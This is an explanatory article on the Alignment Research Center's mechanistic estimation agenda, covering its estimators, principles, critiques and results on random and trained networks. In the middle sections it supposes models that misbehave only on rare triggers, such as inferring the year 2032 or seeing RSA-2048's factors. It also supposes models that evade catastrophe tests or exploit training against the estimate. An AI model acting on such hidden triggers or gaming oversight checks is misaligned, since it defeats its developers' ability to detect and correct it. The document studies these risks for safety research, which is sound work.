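ARC conjectures that something like cumulant propagation exists for every computation with random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network architecture, or any other type of computation, with parameters θ. It takes a random context c and a random input x, and outputs a number. The principle claims that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most proportional in length to θ, such that G satisfies three conditions for every ε > 0:

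- Its running time is at most of order 1/ε² runs of M.
- Its squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output:

$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-E_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M(c,x)\big]$$

- It is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces the estimate from the structure of M.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs. The context c prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, because one short explanation must serve for many different questions. For random MLPs, c consists of all the weights, and θ and π are empty because random weights, unlike trained ones, have no special structure that needs explaining.

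The third condition has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule that an estimator may never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as to its outputs. For example, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimator may not infer that they are correlated in general.

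An example from number theory shows how a mechanistic estimator differs from a sampler. Suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰ has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average value. We check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with the value +1 and 480 with the value −1. A sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that had no reason to connect the values of different numbers would still guess 0 for those it had not checked, so its estimate would be 40/2³⁰, about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimator may choose the 1,000 numbers at random, because the rule restricts only what it infers from them.

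Such an estimator can be badly wrong. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but the estimator starts from a guess of 0 and checks only a hundred inputs, its estimate will stay close to 0. ARC argues that a circuit would not always output 1 by coincidence, so there must be a short explanation, and the estimator should receive it. This part of the conjecture has the least support so far. Wu and colleagues point out that it would imply one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

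The principle requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling, because some computations have no structure to explain. Suppose a circuit ignores all but ten of its input bits, and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those bits are as irregular as coin tosses. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half of the settings and guess 1/2 for the others. Its average squared error is 0.00012, a modest improvement on the 0.00049 from 512 independent random samples.

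The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC had hoped for a slightly stronger principle than matching sampling, that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is possible for several problems, including random k-SAT formulas, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not refute the matching sampling principle itself.

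### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also built estimators for problems in which the output is a product of many simple random factors. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes their common method, which multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the product after each step to keep it manageable. Because the remaining factors are random with a known distribution, one can work out in advance which parts of the current product are likely to affect the final average, and keep only those.

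The first of these problems is to estimate the fraction of directions x that have a nonnegative dot product with each of k random vectors. This fraction is the volume of an intersection of k half-spaces. The problem is again the perceptron with real-valued weights, where x is the weights and the vectors are the patterns. The perceptron's capacity describes when this volume typically vanishes, whereas ARC's estimator estimates the volume for k particular vectors.

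For half-spaces, the parts worth keeping are polynomials of low degree in x. For two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, the exact answer is 1/3. Keeping only constants treats the half-spaces as independent and gives 1/4. Keeping terms of degree one adds cos 60°/(2π), which raises the estimate to 0.330, and terms of degree three bring it to 0.333. In n dimensions, the method matches sampling by keeping terms only up to degree d, where d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε².

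The same approach estimates the fraction of settings that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, and again it matches sampling up to logarithmic factors. This is a much weaker result than the cavity method's prediction of the typical number of solutions, because the matching sampling principle limits the error in the fraction itself, while the cavity method estimates its logarithm. Estimating the fraction as 0 would make the error in the logarithm infinite, but it can still match sampling. At density 4, the fraction averages about e^(−0.534n), and its square averages about e^(−1.009n). For 1,000 variables, an estimator that always returned 0 would therefore match sampling until the number of samples exceeded about 10²⁰⁶.

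If every entry of a matrix is +1 or −1 at random, any two terms of its permanent are uncorrelated, so one can match sampling by adding up as many terms as time allows and guessing 0 for the rest. Matrices of random 0s and 1s are harder because the terms of their permanents are correlated, and ARC's method still falls short of sampling on them. These estimators aim only for a small average error over random matrices, whereas the Bethe permanent is within a factor of √2ⁿ of the true permanent for every nonnegative matrix.

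### Compared with the cavity method

Cumulant propagation has more in common with belief propagation than with the cavity method itself, because it runs on one given system:

| | Cavity method | Belief propagation | Cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed independent | The neighbours of a removed variable | The neighbours of a removed variable | Neurons in a layer, apart from the cumulants it tracks |
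| Correction | Clusters of solutions | Loops, or joint tables for small groups of variables | Cumulants of higher order |
| Ways to buy accuracy | More levels of clusters | More loops or larger groups | A larger K, if the network is wide enough for its depth |
| What it describes | A typical random instance | One given instance | One given network |

Once their messages have settled, running the cavity method or belief propagation longer does not make either more accurate. Improving the estimate requires a different calculation, such as survey propagation in place of belief propagation. Cumulant propagation has a single setting, K, and for random networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove how fast its error falls as the width grows. But they cannot guarantee that it can reach every desired accuracy for a network of fixed width, and nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match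 sampling there as ε shrinks to zero.

The network problem is also easier because influence in an MLP runs only forwards, so a neuron's output never returns to it. There is therefore no echo to subtract, unlike in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and no need to remove a neuron before estimating its inputs. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, lack this advantage, and ARC expects them to be much harder.

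The inputs are also independent by construction, and unlike in k-SAT, no constraints divide them into clusters. The success of cumulant propagation here therefore does not show that cumulants would work when there is clustering.

The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it allows large errors for unusual networks. For example, three neurons could behave like X, Y and XY, where X and Y are independent coin tosses with values ±1. Their pairwise covariances are zero, but their third cumulant is 1, so an estimator with K = 2 would miss the relation. Random weights in a wide network almost never produce such a large third cumulant, but someone could choose weights that do.

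## From random networks to trained ones

ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of trained networks mainly because some failures may be too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The failure could still become common if the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers from its inputs that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

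The usual remedy is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to behave better on them. This requires an example of the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) proposes estimating the probability of failure over a distribution of inputs instead. Testers who cannot write a convincing article from 2032 could randomise the details they are unsure of. The estimator would only have to detect that some combination of details triggers the failure, and developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

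Knowing the model's structure could make very small probabilities easy to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The Alignment Research Center points out in *Competing with sampling* that about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

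The product is right only if the conditions are independent. In a wide random network, neurons are nearly independent because the weights are random, but training could create almost any relation between them. ARC's argument that the method can still work has three premises: if an estimate that assumes independence is badly wrong, there is a structural reason; a short explanation can describe that reason; and an estimator given the explanation will be accurate. To be useful, the method also needs a way to find explanations with a reasonable amount of computation.

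### The no-coincidence principle

ARC calls the first premise the no-coincidence principle. One of its examples is a circuit of reversible gates, which rearranges the possible settings of its input bits. Five bits have 32 settings, and a random rearrangement leaves all of them in place with probability 1/32!, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. If a long, random-looking circuit left every setting in place, one would expect a reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

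Support for the principle comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. Paul Christiano, who now directs ARC, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when a computational experiment gave a surprising result, people have essentially always found an explanation that made their calculations agree with it. He thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, which he considers more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

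In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) doubts ARC's plan. He worked there until January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan, though ARC recommends his critique to readers. His most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the number of rows must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that such a table exists for every multiple of 4.

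The presumption of independence suggests the opposite. Two random rows of length 668 agree in exactly half of their places with probability 3%, and a table of this size has 222,778 pairs of rows. If the pairs are treated as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about 2^(−670,000). But in August, *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge and others, working with Claude, had found one, as well as matrices for every other missing size up to 2,000. Special constructions explain many sizes, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument that covers them all. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

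ARC could say the same about any other unexplained pattern, so the principle is hard to refute. It is easier to test how long explanations have to be and whether anyone can find them.

### Explanations as advice

For the small circuit in the first section, the explanation is that the two AND gates share an input. For a large network, the explanation is a string of bits given to the estimator, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. It may be about as long as the network's list of weights. ARC argues that this is long enough, because it would be another outrageous coincidence for an object to have structure that needs an explanation much longer than the object itself.

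An explanation may be a form of compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of its weights. But running this program takes as long as the original training, which is too slow for an estimator. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center suggests that the advice given to the estimator might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Such advice might show that a network is a typical draw from some unusual distribution, in which case methods like those for random networks might apply. But in June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

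It is also not settled how an estimator should use advice. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose we want the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. Any change that is predictable before a proof is given should already be in the estimate, so the expected change should be zero. This is hard to achieve even in simple settings. For products of correlated Gaussian variables, computing a linear estimator whose errors are uncorrelated with a few simple quantities can be as hard as the hardest counting problems.

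Another difficulty is that nobody has defined "mechanistic". In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that outsiders would ask what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he had no answer. ARC now has a practical answer, which is that an explanation is whatever allows a mechanistic estimator to do at least as well as sampling. Hilton prefers this to ARC's earlier criteria because it makes the explanation's purpose clear. He adds that ARC's researchers can nearly always agree on whether a given method is mechanistic, though they have no test that others could apply. Winer's intuition is that a mechanistic method divides a model into pieces too simple to be dangerous alone and too independent to work together. Researchers can still measure an estimator's error and running time without a definition, but they cannot prove or refute the full conjecture.

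### Recording structure during training

Even a short explanation may be hard to find, and ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named this as the plan's main technical risk. For example, a system of random linear equations can have a hidden solution that satisfies all but a small fraction of them. That solution is a short explanation, but no known efficient method can find it if there are too few equations.

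Cryptography provides a more general objection. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble programs so that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Winer accepts that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

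ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. *Competing with sampling* states this as a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The resulting estimates only have to match sampling on average over seeds. If E takes exactly as long as T, running both takes twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

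This version also addresses the objection that trained weights are not a typical draw. In the perceptron, for example, training finds solutions in rare dense regions, which the estimate for a typical solution describes badly. E has access to the whole selection process. If T tried thousands of random weight settings and kept the one with the highest average output, E could record this, even if it could not be proved from the final weights.

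Knowing how the selection worked may not be enough, though. Researchers can record every choice survey propagation makes during decimation, but they still have no good description of the formulas that remain after many choices. There is also the practical problem that companies often continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Matolcsi writes that this could be fatal to the plan if ARC missed the original training, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

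Christiano hopes that if gradient descent can find complex behaviour, it can also find the explanation with a similar amount of computation. He points out that mathematicians have both discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. He puts the chance that his hope holds for neural networks below 50%, and ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Matolcsi reports that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%, while his own estimate is close to zero.

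### Real inputs

ARC's results so far are for inputs from a simple known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. Winer suggests learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the model's weights to look good to us, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

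In the simplest case, we know that the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 but don't know their mean. Suppose the mean is actually 0 and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. Among 1,000 samples, we expect only one or two to exceed 3, so counting them gives a typical error of 86%. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability from it, the typical error is 10%. But if the inputs are not Gaussian, the calculated probability may be far off however many samples we use.

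Matolcsi describes a harder case in *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing in one prompt would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occurred together, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. This correlation is a fact about people, so analysing the model may not reveal it. ARC's position was that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for detecting deliberate deception but doubts that it would help to predict accidental misbehaviour. He also says he never understood exactly what it meant for a model to "know" something in this sense.

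His deeper concern is where explanation should stop. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if ARC can accept such facts without explanation, it might also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which is what needs explaining. Trying to explain everything could also waste effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not what connects them, the search for an explanation might end up rediscovering gravity.

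In a 2026 reply posted under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC says it used to think it might have to accept some facts about computations as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about the data as given. Those facts should be as simple as possible, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". By contrast, the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. The explanation should describe all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator can use extra computing time to work out unstructured details.

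This makes explaining a chatbot a separate problem from explaining a chess program, whose environment is entirely computational. It does not yet provide a method for either. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data but now sees a series of well-defined technical questions about it.

### Training against the estimate

If developers train a model to minimise its estimated probability of catastrophe, training may make the model safer, or it may move the weights to a point where the estimate is too low. Wu and colleagues suspected that systematic errors of this kind hurt their results when they trained a small network using cumulant propagation.

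ARC again proposes updating the explanation throughout training. Whenever the model acquires a new fact or skill, the estimator should receive it too, so that the model cannot use anything the estimator lacks. The train-and-explain conjecture does not directly guarantee this, because in the conjecture E is chosen after T is fixed, whereas T depends on E if the training uses the estimates.

Some triggers may also be too rare for training to remove. One of Christiano's examples, which Matolcsi discusses, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If the test inputs contain random primes of the right size, the chance that one of them is a factor is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate would then create almost no training pressure to remove the trigger. Hilton suggests describing the inputs indirectly,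 which can be done without being able to produce one. His example is the set of inputs that a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, turns into a long string of zeros. One could similarly specify all inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. ARC does not yet have a method that could use such a description with a trained network.

An accurate estimate also depends on a reliable test for catastrophes. If a model can produce harmful outputs that pass the test, the estimated probability of catastrophe will be too low because the test misses them. ARC hopes to detect such cases by checking whether an output passes for the usual reasons, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to Winer, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture.

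### Evidence from trained networks

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on language models with one, two or four layers and up to about a million parameters. The input tokens (words or parts of words) were independent random draws. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular one, such as "tree". The true probabilities, which they measured separately with about a billion runs of the model, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

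The best of their ARC-style methods, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs and splits each set of final-layer activations into two parts, a and b. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every a with every b. Suppose the target token requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability 1/10,000. Among 100,000 samples, about ten will have the unusual a and about ten the unusual b, but probably none will have both. The 10¹⁰ pairs, however, will include about 100 with both. Sorting the parts lets the method count these pairs without checking each one.

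This did better than ordinary sampling, but two versions of importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling changes the input distribution to make the rare event more common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. One version raised the probability of tokens that made the target more likely. The other moved step by step from one input to another, favouring inputs more likely to produce the target. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to the activations was among the worst methods, because it described extreme values badly.

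Matolcsi counts this as a negative result for ARC's approach. But it is a weak test, because the recombination method still depends on samples and uses only the last layer. Hilton acknowledges that methods that treat the model as a black box were performing better, and says that ARC then turned to simpler networks to develop its theory.

One of these has a very wide hidden layer with random weights and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation may fail here because training can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. ARC instead writes the output, before its final activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs and calculates its cumulants from the coefficients. If the polynomial were xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A and standard Gaussian inputs x, its third cumulant would be 8 times the trace of A³. For higher degrees, each cumulant is an infinite sum of similar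 products of the coefficients. The coefficients can serve as the explanation, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. In 2025, *Competing with sampling* reported that brute force could approximate the sum if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and that faster methods were only partly worked out.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of random numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

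| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much better than sampling |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the correct answer is the position of the smaller one. The smallest network effectively compares a₁x₁ with a₂x₂, where the coefficients depend on which region of the plane contains the inputs. Near the line x₁ = x₂, the coefficients differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside this line. Together, the wedges cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

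ARC also adds up how surprising each fact in the explanation is. The signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparisons between coefficients in four regions for 4 bits, and the near-equality of the coefficients in two other regions for 22 bits, which makes 40 bits in total. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the amount of selection that went into finding the weights, and thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

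Checking every region becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network. In the 432-parameter network, it worked out what five of the sixteen neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one particular number left out, which is the second largest overall when the number left out is the largest. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

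ARC has invited others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says it would consider this a major breakthrough. To rule out a lucky guess, the method must also work on average when random noise is added to the weights. Later in 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain "even the simplest networks" as completely as it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.
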